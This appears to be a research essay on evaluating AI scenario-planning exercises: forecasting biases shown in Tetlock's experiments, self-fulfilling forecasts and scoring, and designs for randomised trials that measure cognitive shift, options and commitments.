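People also tend to raise their estimates when someone splits an outcome into several routes. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that outsiders will get hold of an AI company's best model within five years. A colleague then asks separately for the chance that the first leak will come from a foreign spy, from a dishonest employee and from the model copying itself out. The official says 7%, 6% and 5%, a total of 18%. Only one leak can be the first, so the answers should total no more than 10%.

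The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The official may have forgotten about dishonest employees at first, in which case 18% could be the better estimate. To find out whether considering more routes improves people's judgement, researchers have to compare those people's estimates with what happens.

### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Tetlock made this comparison with political experts and described it in his 2005 book. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). The experts imagined how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop, and gave probabilities before and after the exercise. They began with a vague possibility and made it increasingly specific. In one version, Quebec seceded, the Maritime provinces stayed with Ontario, and Alberta considered joining the United States.

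Each expert's probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so they became less accurate as well as less consistent. Tetlock attributed this to the vivid images and plausible plots, which made it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

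Some experts were more susceptible than others. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but the exercise inflated their probabilities more than hedgehogs', and specialists' more than those of educated people from other fields, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the odder possibilities. The effect was also larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew with the amount of detail. This is awkward for planners, who would tend to invite open-minded specialists.

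When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise. In an invented example, a fox begins with 70% for a united Canada, 20% for Quebec alone leaving and 10% for a complete break-up. After the exercise, the fox gives 80%, 48% and 32%, a total of 160%. Scaling these down to 100% gives 50%, 30% and 20%, so the fox still thinks a complete break-up is twice as likely as before the exercise, despite having received no new evidence. If Canada stays together, the fox's Brier score over the three outcomes worsens from 0.14 to 0.38.

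LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and that evidence does depend on how history turned out. Supporters of independence lost Quebec's 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point. If they had won, experts who had raised their probabilities for a break-up would have looked wise, but the total of 158% would still have been a mistake.

It is also unclear whether scenarios would make AI forecasts less accurate. Tetlock's forecasters generally expected too much change, so an exercise that made change seem more likely was bound to make their forecasts worse on average. Since 2022, AI forecasters have mostly expected too little. A vivid story about rapid progress might therefore have improved their forecasts, but only by luck, since it would have pushed them in the same direction if progress had stalled.

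People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Tetlock did find that scenario exercises about the actual conditions of the time partly corrected this in both groups. But when experts imagined alternative histories instead, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

LeCompte reports that members of the public who can't check forecasters' records rely on simple signs of quality, such as fame or the amount of detail in a scenario, and that these signs may even be associated with lower accuracy. Experts who tell detailed stories are therefore likely to persuade people whether or not they are right.

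### The Brookings critique of "futurethink"

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the American think tank Brookings, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply this psychology to AI and national security. They use "futurethink" to mean making predictions about new technologies from fictional scenarios, and they understand why officials do it. People who think in probabilities tend to round small ones down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they found the plot highly unlikely. Officials who ask what is possible can avoid that mistake, but they are prone to others.

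A frightening scenario can mislead because people who read it tend to focus on how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. They blame the doctrine for excessive vigilance about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and they expect stories of AI catastrophe to crowd out other scenarios similarly.

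Planning for one danger can also increase another. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who noted that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the military to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert and to design its decision-making for speed, which made an accidental launch more likely. If the scenarios contributed to this, they had an enormous impact, though they would not have been the only cause, since the Soviet Union was building missiles that could reach America quickly.

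A false story can also lead to a good decision. President Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise, and the money may still have been well spent. In 2001, the Dark Winter exercise simulated a smallpox attack. No such attack followed, but the exercise exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal officials, which would matter in many other emergencies.

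Montgomery and Nelson want governments to keep using scenarios. They recommend including ordinary futures alongside exotic ones, involving people who know the technology, and looking for lessons that would apply beyond the story. This is good advice, but their standard of realism, a "minimal rewrite of the future", is harder to defend. It rules out heroic assumptions about technology, such as machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. An official who followed this rule in 2020 would probably have rejected a scenario in which AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, as it did in July 2025. Along with fantasies, the rule excludes the rapid progress that makes AI hard to plan for.

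### Do the planners' replies work?

Planners usually recommend considering several contrasting scenarios so that people aren't carried away by one, but a set can mislead too. Reading only one is clearly risky, since experts' judgements in the freight workshops moved towards whichever scenario they had read. Yet when Tetlock's experts considered many possibilities, they came to see all of them as likelier. Montgomery and Nelson add that decision-makers often fix on one scenario even when they have several. A contrasting set may also be unbalanced, since it is easier to write a gripping story about a machine that escapes than about ten years of modest software improvements.

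A group could counter the effect by combining scenarios with forecasts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes researchers trying to combine the two. Users would write down probabilities for a few well-defined events before reading the scenarios and again afterwards. They would check that the probabilities of competing outcomes added up to 100% and give a reason for every large change. Someone whose only reason was the story itself would have grounds to return to their first estimate.

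The second reply is that scenarios are for preparation, so it doesn't matter much what users believe. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight organisation, says the aim is to prepare strategies that are robust across a range of plausible futures. Tetlock's research gives this some support. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance on questions about five years ahead. If forecasters can't say which future is coming, it makes sense to prepare for several.

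However, preparation costs money, and nobody can prepare for everything. If progress is slow, the labour ministry pays an extra £100m for its flexibility. Even officials who refuse to give probabilities have to decide which futures to take seriously, and a vivid one may get more attention than it deserves. A scenario can also make preparation harder, as it did at Beta Co., where managers saw the threat to their main product and then carried on as before.

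There is also little evidence that scenarios make strategies more robust. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), in which RAND researchers reviewed 52 works, found no study that had thoroughly tested this claim by checking how organisations later performed. It did find a reason to doubt the claim in the work of an American commission that had warned, before 2001, of a mass terrorist attack. The commission had examined 20 scenario studies of national security, all of which tended to extrapolate from current concerns, so people who used them would have been prepared mostly for problems they already worried about.

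Planners have a stronger case when they say that a scenario can be valuable because it helps prevent what it describes. Suppose an AI company reads a story in which spies steal its best model, tightens its security and never suffers a theft. It would be wrong to count the scenario as a failed prediction, but the company would also have suffered no theft if no spy had ever tried. Its security logs could help show which explanation is right. If the new controls stopped an intruder whom the old ones would have let in, the scenario probably helped. Scenario writers need evidence of this kind to justify taking credit when a disaster doesn't happen.

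### Forecasts and scenarios that change what happens

Publishing a forecast can make the predicted event more likely (a *self-fulfilling* forecast) or less likely (a *self-defeating* one). Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI can change what they predict. Forecasts that AGI is close may draw investors and researchers into the field and bring it closer, while forecasts that it is distant may reduce investment and slow progress. Forecasts may also provoke regulation that changes the course of AI in ways nobody intended.

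Sarma and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues see this as useful because it helped firms and governments coordinate their plans. But it also means that the industry's efforts, as well as Moore's foresight, made the forecast accurate.

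Accuracy scores are less reliable when forecasts affect the events they predict. The Brier score rewards honest forecasters on the assumption that this doesn't happen. Suppose a government responds to warnings, so that the chance of an AI disaster is 60% minus half of the published probability. Suppose also that investors respond to forecasts of an AI breakthrough, so that its chance is 10% plus four-fifths of the published probability. A forecaster would then get the following results.

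| Published probability | Chance of the disaster | Expected Brier score | Chance of the breakthrough | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.45 | 18% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 42% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 15% | 0.69 | 82% | 0.15 |

If a forecaster publishes 40% for the disaster, the resulting chance is 40%, so the forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who publishes 90% reduces the chance to 15% and gets the worst score in the table. For the breakthrough, publishing 10% or 90% earns a better score than publishing 40%, even though 40% is closer to the resulting chance, because the score improves when the forecast pushes the event towards near certainty in either direction. The numbers are invented, but the Brier score can reward something other than honesty whenever a forecast affects the event. Exaggerating warnings wouldn't be a good long-term policy, because a government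 that noticed the exaggeration would stop responding.

Claims of impact also become harder to interpret. A scenario about an AI race between the United States and China could convince each government that the other is racing, so that both speed up. The scenario would then have changed what people think and do, and events would resemble it more closely. It would do well on both impact and accuracy even though it had made the world more dangerous.

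A scenario can have the opposite effect from the one its writers intended. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anticipating futures* that a narrative helps a plan gain support but doesn't guarantee success, because other people can change its purpose or hijack it, and no single group controls how it develops. For example, a company could use a scenario's warning about an AI race to argue for more investment. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the writers' aims that the scenario's effect was good.

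Agreement among forecasters isn't much reassurance either. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors. If several groups publish similar dates after reading the same scenario, they have not independently confirmed it.

### A good outcome, a good process and a good match

Clare Harries's 2003 article *Correspondence to what? Coherence to what?* examines what makes decision-making with scenarios good. The European Environment Agency cites it in saying that few scholars evaluate scenarios critically. Researchers who study judgement use *correspondence* for a match between a judgement and the world, and *coherence* for judgements that fit together, such as probabilities that add up to 100%. People can have either without the other. When Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for Canada's future that totalled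 158%, they were incoherent regardless of what happened there. An expert who gives 95% to the wrong outcome and 5% to the right one is coherent, but the judgement corresponds poorly to the world.

Accuracy and coherence are both difficult to judge in scenarios. Contrasting scenarios can't all match what happens, so an evaluator has to decide whether to compare events with one story, with the range the set covers, or with the stories' causal assumptions. Coherence could mean that the parts of a story fit together, that the users' probabilities are consistent with each other, or that the users' decision fits their aims.

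It helps to judge the labour ministry's result, its officials' reasoning and the scenario's accuracy separately. If a vivid story persuades the officials to sign the short contracts against the evidence, and rapid automation then arrives, the scenario was right and the ministry saves money, but the officials were lucky. If they instead weigh the evidence, put the chance of rapid automation at 10% and sign the long contract, they have reasoned well, even if automation arrives and the ministry loses money. Cognitive shift is the impact criterion closest to good reasoning, but a scenario can change officials' minds and leave them reasoning worse than before.

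### One scenario, four results

In the ministry's scenario, AI will make the training useless after three years. The officials may or may not act on the scenario, and it may or may not come true, which gives four combinations.

| | Accurate: AI makes the training useless after three years | Not accurate: progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact: the ministry signs two-year contracts** | It stops after four years and pays £440m, a saving of £560m | It pays £1,100m, £100m more than under the long contract |
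| **No impact: the ministry signs the ten-year contract** | It pays £1,000m, including seven years of useless training | It pays £1,000m for training that stays useful |

The cheapest and the most expensive results both occur when the scenario has impact. An evaluator who looked only at impact would rate the two cells in the top row equally. A forecaster would give the two cells on the left the same score, although one costs the ministry £560m more than the other.

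The costs don't show whether the officials made a good decision either. If the evidence at the time supported a 30% chance of rapid automation, the short contracts were the better choice on average, even if progress turned out to be slow. At 5%, they were the worse choice, even if the ministry ended up saving £560m.

The top right cell is the hardest to judge because it also includes disasters that were prevented. The AI company that tightened its security and never lost its model acted on a scenario that didn't come true, and so did the ministry that spent £100m on flexibility it never needed.

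## How could the impact criteria be validated for AI scenario exercises?

The labour ministry whose officials overestimated the chance of rapid automation met all three impact criteria and still made a worse decision. Before anyone relies on the criteria, researchers would have to *validate* them by showing that the measures capture what planners intend and that people who score well on them tend to make better decisions.

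### What a valid measure has to do

Psychologists often use questionnaires to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. They check whether a new questionnaire captures the intended concept (construct validity), whether its results differ from those of measures of other things (discriminant validity), and whether its scores correlate with something that matters in the world (criterion validity).

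Asking participants whether a workshop changed their thinking is a poor way to measure a cognitive shift, because people misjudge how things affect them. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

A measure of cognitive shift also has to capture something other than enjoyment. An evaluator can check this by asking participants how much they enjoyed the exercise. If their answers predict the cognitive-shift scores almost perfectly, the evaluator has only measured enjoyment.

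Persuasion is harder to rule out, because a persuaded person's beliefs really have changed. One possible test is to put a weak claim into a scenario. For the labour ministry, this could be a passing remark that job losses always appear in official statistics within a month. Officials who had learned to examine assumptions should question the remark, while those who had merely absorbed the story would repeat it. The organisers would have to correct the claim after the study.

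Even a measure that passes these tests may be unrelated to the quality of decisions. A workshop can change officials' beliefs without improving their decisions, just as a drug can lower a patient's blood pressure without prolonging the patient's life. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of the decisions.

### Goodspeed's framework

Goodspeed (2017), in *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning*, reviewed 17 evaluations of scenario projects in urban planning, environmental work and management. Most surveyed participants before and after a workshop. Only a few researchers had looked for changes in institutions, and only two studies covered wider results, such as where houses were built. Goodspeed also sorted the possible outcomes to measure by kind and by level.

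| Level | Psychological | Institutional | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or region | Community learning | Community capacity | Progress towards the plan's goals |
| Organisation | Collective learning | Policies, programmes and practices | Official plans, laws, regulations and their implementation |
| Individual | New knowledge, values and relationships | Shared mental models | Changes in daily behaviour |

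A cognitive shift belongs mostly in the psychological column, though Goodspeed counts shared mental models as institutional. Motivated change belongs mainly in the middle row, under institutions and systems. Improved options have no cell. Goodspeed recognises that better decisions are the main aim of scenario planning, but he left them out because he wanted outcomes that would suit many projects, and what counts as a better decision depends on the project. An evaluator of AI exercises would have to add improved options to the framework.

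The studies he reviewed show why each outcome needs its own measure. Marisa Zapata interviewed 13 participants in a Californian project five years later and found that some had changed how they thought but little had changed in their organisations. In another study, water managers who worked with climate scenarios changed some of their attitudes but not the actions they preferred. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would have called both projects successful.

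Goodspeed also distinguishes two ways of checking whether a plan affected an organisation. One is *conformance*, which means later actions match the plan, and the other is *utilisation*, which means people used the plan when deciding what to do. An organisation can use a plan well and still depart from it, for example when the plan includes an action meant only for a crisis that never comes.

He tested the framework by interviewing five professionals from three projects. That is enough to show that the categories make sense to practitioners, but not that the measures are valid. His timescale is also a problem for AI, because he suggests waiting at least five years before checking a plan's goals against city statistics. One study found that only 14 of 29 local governments around Sacramento had updated their general plans seven years after the region adopted its blueprint.

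### Measuring a cognitive shift

Goodspeed doubts that most projects can measure changes in mental models, because researchers define the term in many ways and few projects leave anything to compare. He mentions one rigorous method, comparing diagrams of cause and effect that participants drew before and after an exercise. Most city projects don't produce such diagrams, but the organisers of an AI exercise could ask participants to draw them.

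Each participant would answer a question such as what determines how many office jobs AI replaces by 2032. They would write down the factors, draw arrows between them, and mark whether each factor raises or lowers the next. Suppose an official draws five arrows before the workshop and seven afterwards, and four appear both times. The two maps then contain eight different arrows, half of which they share.

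People rarely draw the same map twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. If people who attended an unrelated workshop keep 70% of their arrows from their first map to their second, and people who attended the scenario workshop keep 50%, the scenario workshop accounts for only 20 percentage points of the change. Drawing a map may itself make people think, so everyone in the comparison has to draw one.

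This calculation counts a foolish change as much as a sensible one. Specialists should therefore rate the evidence for every arrow added or removed, without knowing who drew the map or when. An official would get credit for adding an arrow from AI research to faster AI progress, but not for becoming certain that all office work will disappear by 2029.

The organisers should ask for a third map a year later, because a change that fades in a week is of little use. A follow-up after that long is feasible. In *Evaluating immediate and long-term impacts of qualitative group model building workshops*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2013) assessed four groups just before and just after a three-hour workshop, and again 12 months later.

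### Rating options

To measure improved options, an evaluator could give each participant 20 minutes before and after the workshop to list what their organisation might do about a problem. Someone would type the lists in the same format, remove giveaways such as scenario names, and shuffle them. Judges who didn't know which group a list came from would then rate each option on how useful and feasible it was. Scoring each person's best two or three options makes more sense than averaging them all, since an organisation needs only one good idea.

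Judges will disagree, and their disagreement makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of 0.4. The reliability of one judge's ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between lists, is then 0.4. For the average of five judges it is

5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.77.

The number of participants a study needs to detect a given real difference is inversely proportional to the reliability of its ratings. A study with one judge would need 2.5 times as many participants as one with perfect ratings, but with five judges it would need only 1.3 times as many. Judges are much easier to recruit than ministers, so adding judges is a practical way to improve a study.

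### Checking commitments

Testing whether an exercise motivated change requires a record made before the change. At the end of the workshop, participants could write down what they intend to do, by what date, and which document would prove it, then leave the list with a third party. After six and twelve months, a checker who didn't know which workshop they had attended would look for the evidence in budgets, minutes, contracts and published policies. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, likewise want every exercise to end with named people responsible for each action and a date for reporting back.

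Participants should also list what they already planned to do. In Lockhart, a small Texas city in Goodspeed's study, the authorities were rebuilding a major street with bicycle lanes, as the scenario project had proposed, but the plan predated the project, which had only adopted and refined it. An evaluator who compared the project's report with the street would have given the scenarios too much credit.

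Relying on documents can also lead an evaluator to give a scenario exercise too little credit. Goodspeed points out that people may absorb an idea so thoroughly that they stop mentioning where it came from. The evaluator should therefore interview them as well.

A broken commitment isn't always a failure, because new evidence may have made the action pointless. Participants could therefore make some commitments conditional, such as "if AI passes this test, we will stop signing long contracts". The checker would count a conditional commitment as kept if the condition was never met, or if it was met and the organisation did what it had promised.

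### A trial with three groups

Researchers could use these measures in a randomised trial, assigning people to a day-long scenario workshop, a forecast briefing of the same length, or a workshop on an unrelated subject such as negotiation. Participants in the briefing would hear the best available probabilities for AI developments and discuss what to do about them.

Comparing the scenario workshop with the unrelated one shows whether it has any effect beyond that of spending a day with colleagues away from the office. Comparing it with the briefing shows whether scenarios add anything to a forecast-based discussion of AI. The second comparison is more relevant to planners, because an organisation preparing for AI could choose either a scenario workshop or a briefing.

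Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group would then outscore about 69% of the other. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve. The number of people needed in each group, or *arm*, is

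2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63.

Having to estimate the standard deviation raises this number slightly, to 64. But people who spend a day together influence one another, so the researchers must multiply the 64 by the design effect, as with the freight experts' repeated answers. For workshops of 12 people and a correlation of 0.1 within each workshop, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each arm then needs about 134 people, which rounds up to 12 workshops.

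| Correlation within a workshop | People per arm | Workshops of 12 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 134 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 275 | 23 |
| 1 | 768 | 64 |

The bottom row applies when all 12 participants work for one ministry and make one decision together. Each participant may have a different mental map, but there is only one contract to check. Motivated change is therefore the hardest criterion to test, since it could require 64 organisations per arm, while a cognitive shift might require only 12 workshops.

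Smaller effects also need bigger trials. A scenario workshop and a good briefing may well differ in effect by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, to more than 500 per arm even with a correlation of 0.1.

If the correlation is 0.1 and the effect is the larger one, the three arms together need 36 workshops and 432 people. A study of this size is feasible with ordinary officials and analysts as participants. AI Futures Project has run about 35 tabletop exercises, each roughly the size of one of these workshops, and forecasting researchers have organised much larger experiments.

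A trial of senior decision-makers would be too small even if all of them gave up a day and accepted random assignment. A generous estimate is that ten companies and ten governments each have 20 people whose decisions could change the course of AI, or 400 in total. If a quarter of them agreed to take part, each arm would have about 33 people, and the trial could reliably detect only an effect of at least one standard deviation.

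Researchers could reduce the number of participants needed by adjusting for people's scores before the workshop. If these have a correlation of 0.7 with the later scores, the adjustment removes about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49) and roughly halves the number needed. Several organisers could also run small trials with identical measures and pool the results. The existing studies are hard to pool because their methods and outcomes differ so much.

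Busy people might also accept a waiting list more readily than a negotiation class. A lottery would assign each person to attend the scenario workshop in either January or July. The researchers would compare the two groups in June, before the second group attended. They could not make the twelve-month comparison, because by then both groups would have attended.

Whatever design they choose, the researchers should publish their measures and planned analysis beforehand. All 16 publications in Crawford's review reported some effect, and a trial with several measures gives researchers many chances to find one.

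### Accuracy as a check on impact

A trial like this could show that scenarios change people's maps, options and commitments. Forecasting is a way to test whether those changes are improvements.

The most direct check is to ask all participants the same questions about AI and score their answers when the questions resolve. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would suit a trial that follows people for a year. The questions must cover subjects that the briefing left out, or participants who received it could score well by remembering its numbers.

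An experiment on geopolitical forecasting shows that this can work. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions. Some volunteers received about 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught them to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. Others learned about probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar events, and others had no training. Over the following year, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still.

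Mellers and colleagues also report accuracy by how long a question had been open. The table gives a simple average across people who forecast alone, people who could see a crowd's forecasts and people in teams. Scores are on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and lower scores are better.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
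| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when the questions were furthest from being resolved. Planners might expect this, since imagination should matter most when little news is available. But the pattern could be due to chance, and the questions stayed open for only about three months on average.

The result seems to contradict Tetlock's earlier experiment, in which imagining many futures for Canada made experts less accurate. The results likely differ because the later training also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If so, the result supports scenario work with a consistency check more than scenario work in general. It also may not apply to AI scenario exercises, because a 45-minute lesson is very different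 from a day spent discussing AI with colleagues.

If all the questions concern one trend, a vivid scenario may make people's forecasts more accurate only because it happens to push them in the right direction. The questions should therefore include some where a dramatic answer is likely to be wrong, such as whether a law will pass or whether a company will dismiss the staff it has talked about replacing.

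Researchers could also test whether participants notice warning signs sooner. Each month they would send everyone 20 short news items and ask which ones matter for their organisation's plans. A year later, a panel that hadn't seen the answers would decide which items had been important. Suppose ten were, and the scenario group flagged eight of these and six of the others, while the comparison group flagged five and one. The scenario group caught more of the important items but was worse at telling them from the unimportant ones. The gap between the share of important items flagged and the share of unimportant items flagged is 80% − 60% = 20 points for the scenario group and 50% − 10% = 40 points for the comparison group. If the researchers didn't count false alarms, they would wrongly conclude that the scenario group was better at recognising warning signs, when it had flagged more items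 of both kinds.

Another test could measure how well participants' choices hold up in scenarios they were never shown, much as AI developers test models on questions kept out of the training data. Researchers would set aside several scenarios before the workshop. Afterwards, judges would assess how each participant's preferred option performed in them, on average and in the worst case. For instance, the ministry's two-year contracts look good if AI makes the training useless, but they would look worse in an unseen scenario where AI progress stalls, every employer wants to retrain staff and the training company refuses to renew.

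*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) presents a library of AI crisis scenarios for governments that could supply such futures. The paper found that scenarios involving the same type of threat differ about as much as scenarios involving different types, so researchers should choose unseen futures by how events unfold, not by labels such as "cyberattack". It also found that every scenario in the library fits at least two of the five worlds in the British set. This makes the library an easy test for anyone who has studied those worlds, so researchers would also need some futures that fit none of them.

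### Building forecasts into the exercise

Planners could collect much of this evidence routinely if they attached forecasting questions to their scenarios. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021, first published 2020) propose combining plausible futures with judgements of how likely they are. They suggest using scenarios to generate groups of testable hypotheses, which *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Mechanical Dolphin's interview with Scoblic, calls "question clusters". Nobody can score a whole story about AI taking over office work, so planners could ask forecasters narrower questions, such as whether a large insurer will halve its claims staff by a given date, whether AI will pass a particular accountancy test, and whether graduate vacancies will fall by a fifth.

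*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, turns this idea into a procedure. A team first agrees on the subject and who will use the results. It then writes scenarios in the usual way, breaks them down into driving forces and observable signals, and turns the signals into forecasting questions. It keeps the questions whose answers would be most useful to the decision-maker and arranges them in a map under the forces they belong to. As forecasts change, the team uses the probabilities and the reasoning behind them to update the scenarios, and it reconsiders its assumptions when a question resolves surprisingly. It then briefs policymakers at times that suit their planning cycle and starts again. One example maps how AI might change now that companies sell agents as desktop products.

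A signal is useful only if it is much likelier in one future than in another. Suppose a ministry gives a 20% chance that AI will automate most AI research within three years. A signal that has a 60% chance of appearing if this is going to happen, and a 20% chance otherwise, would raise the ministry's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

If the signal had a 50% chance of appearing otherwise, the estimate would rise only to 23%. Many striking AI headlines are probably of this kind, because they would appear whether or not AI was about to automate research.

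Forecasting questions would also help an evaluator, since each exercise would leave a dated record of what participants expected. However, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes an exploratory method, and Agachi and colleagues' summary does not compare it with ordinary scenario planning. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) make a similarly modest case to intelligence agencies, presenting forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and other established methods, not a replacement.

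Good questions don't guarantee action either. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and earned top marks on benchmarks designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. An evaluator would still have to check what officials did when a question resolved.

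### What stays hard for AI

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so researchers cannot repeat its arrival to see whether prepared governments do better. They can repeat workshops, which is enough to learn how scenarios affect people's maps and options. But any claim that better options lead to a better outcome for society will rest on argument, or on evidence from smaller crises.

Time is also short. A trial that began in January 2027 would finish its twelve-month checks in 2028 at the earliest. In their November 2026 update, AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timelines most of the research they recommend would come too late. Organisers could start with measures that give results within weeks, such as blind ratings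 of options, and add slower checks if there is time.

Secrecy mainly makes it hard to measure motivated change, because AI companies and intelligence agencies won't let outsiders read their minutes. They could let an auditor with security clearance read them and publish only how many commitments each arm of the trial had kept, though with few organisations in the trial, even those totals might reveal too much.

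A workshop can also spoil the comparison by changing events for everyone in the trial. If one minister in the scenario arm persuaded the government to make AI companies protect their models from theft, the rule would also protect people in the other two arms. The researchers would then find no difference in outcomes between the groups, because the workshop's effect was large enough to reach all of them. This problem is separate from that of warnings that prevent what they describe, and it arises even if the researchers know exactly what the minister did.

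Practitioners object more broadly that trials suit a different kind of problem. Wright, Cairns and colleagues draw on *wicked problems*, which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described in 1973. These problems are each essentially unique. Decision-makers get one attempt, can't refine it by trial and error, and never reach a final test of whether they were right, because the consequences continue indefinitely. Governing transformative AI fits this description well.

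The benefits of preparation may also be large but rare. In a critique that Goodspeed summarises, Clare Harries argued that average financial performance may be the wrong measure of scenario planning, and that researchers should look at how companies perform in crises and recessions. A trial that followed AI officials through a year without a crisis would show the downsides of their flexibility but not its benefits. Testing their options against unseen crises would partly correct this, but judges would have to imagine the benefit.

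Scenario exercises can have benefits that nobody thought to measure. City staff in Denver told Goodspeed that their scenario workshops had produced little new learning, but they valued having an honest conversation about their hopes and worries for the city, which helped them realise that they had common goals. The organisers hadn't expected this, so a trial with measures fixed in advance would have missed it.

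That is a good reason to interview participants as well as score them, but a weaker reason to avoid trials. Colleagues might have had the same honest conversation at a forecast briefing or over lunch, and only a comparison could show whether the exercise made a difference. Wright, Cairns and colleagues recommend scenario planning for wicked problems, but they also say that anecdotes of success are not enough to show that a method works in general. They want planners to state a theory of why it works so that others can test it.
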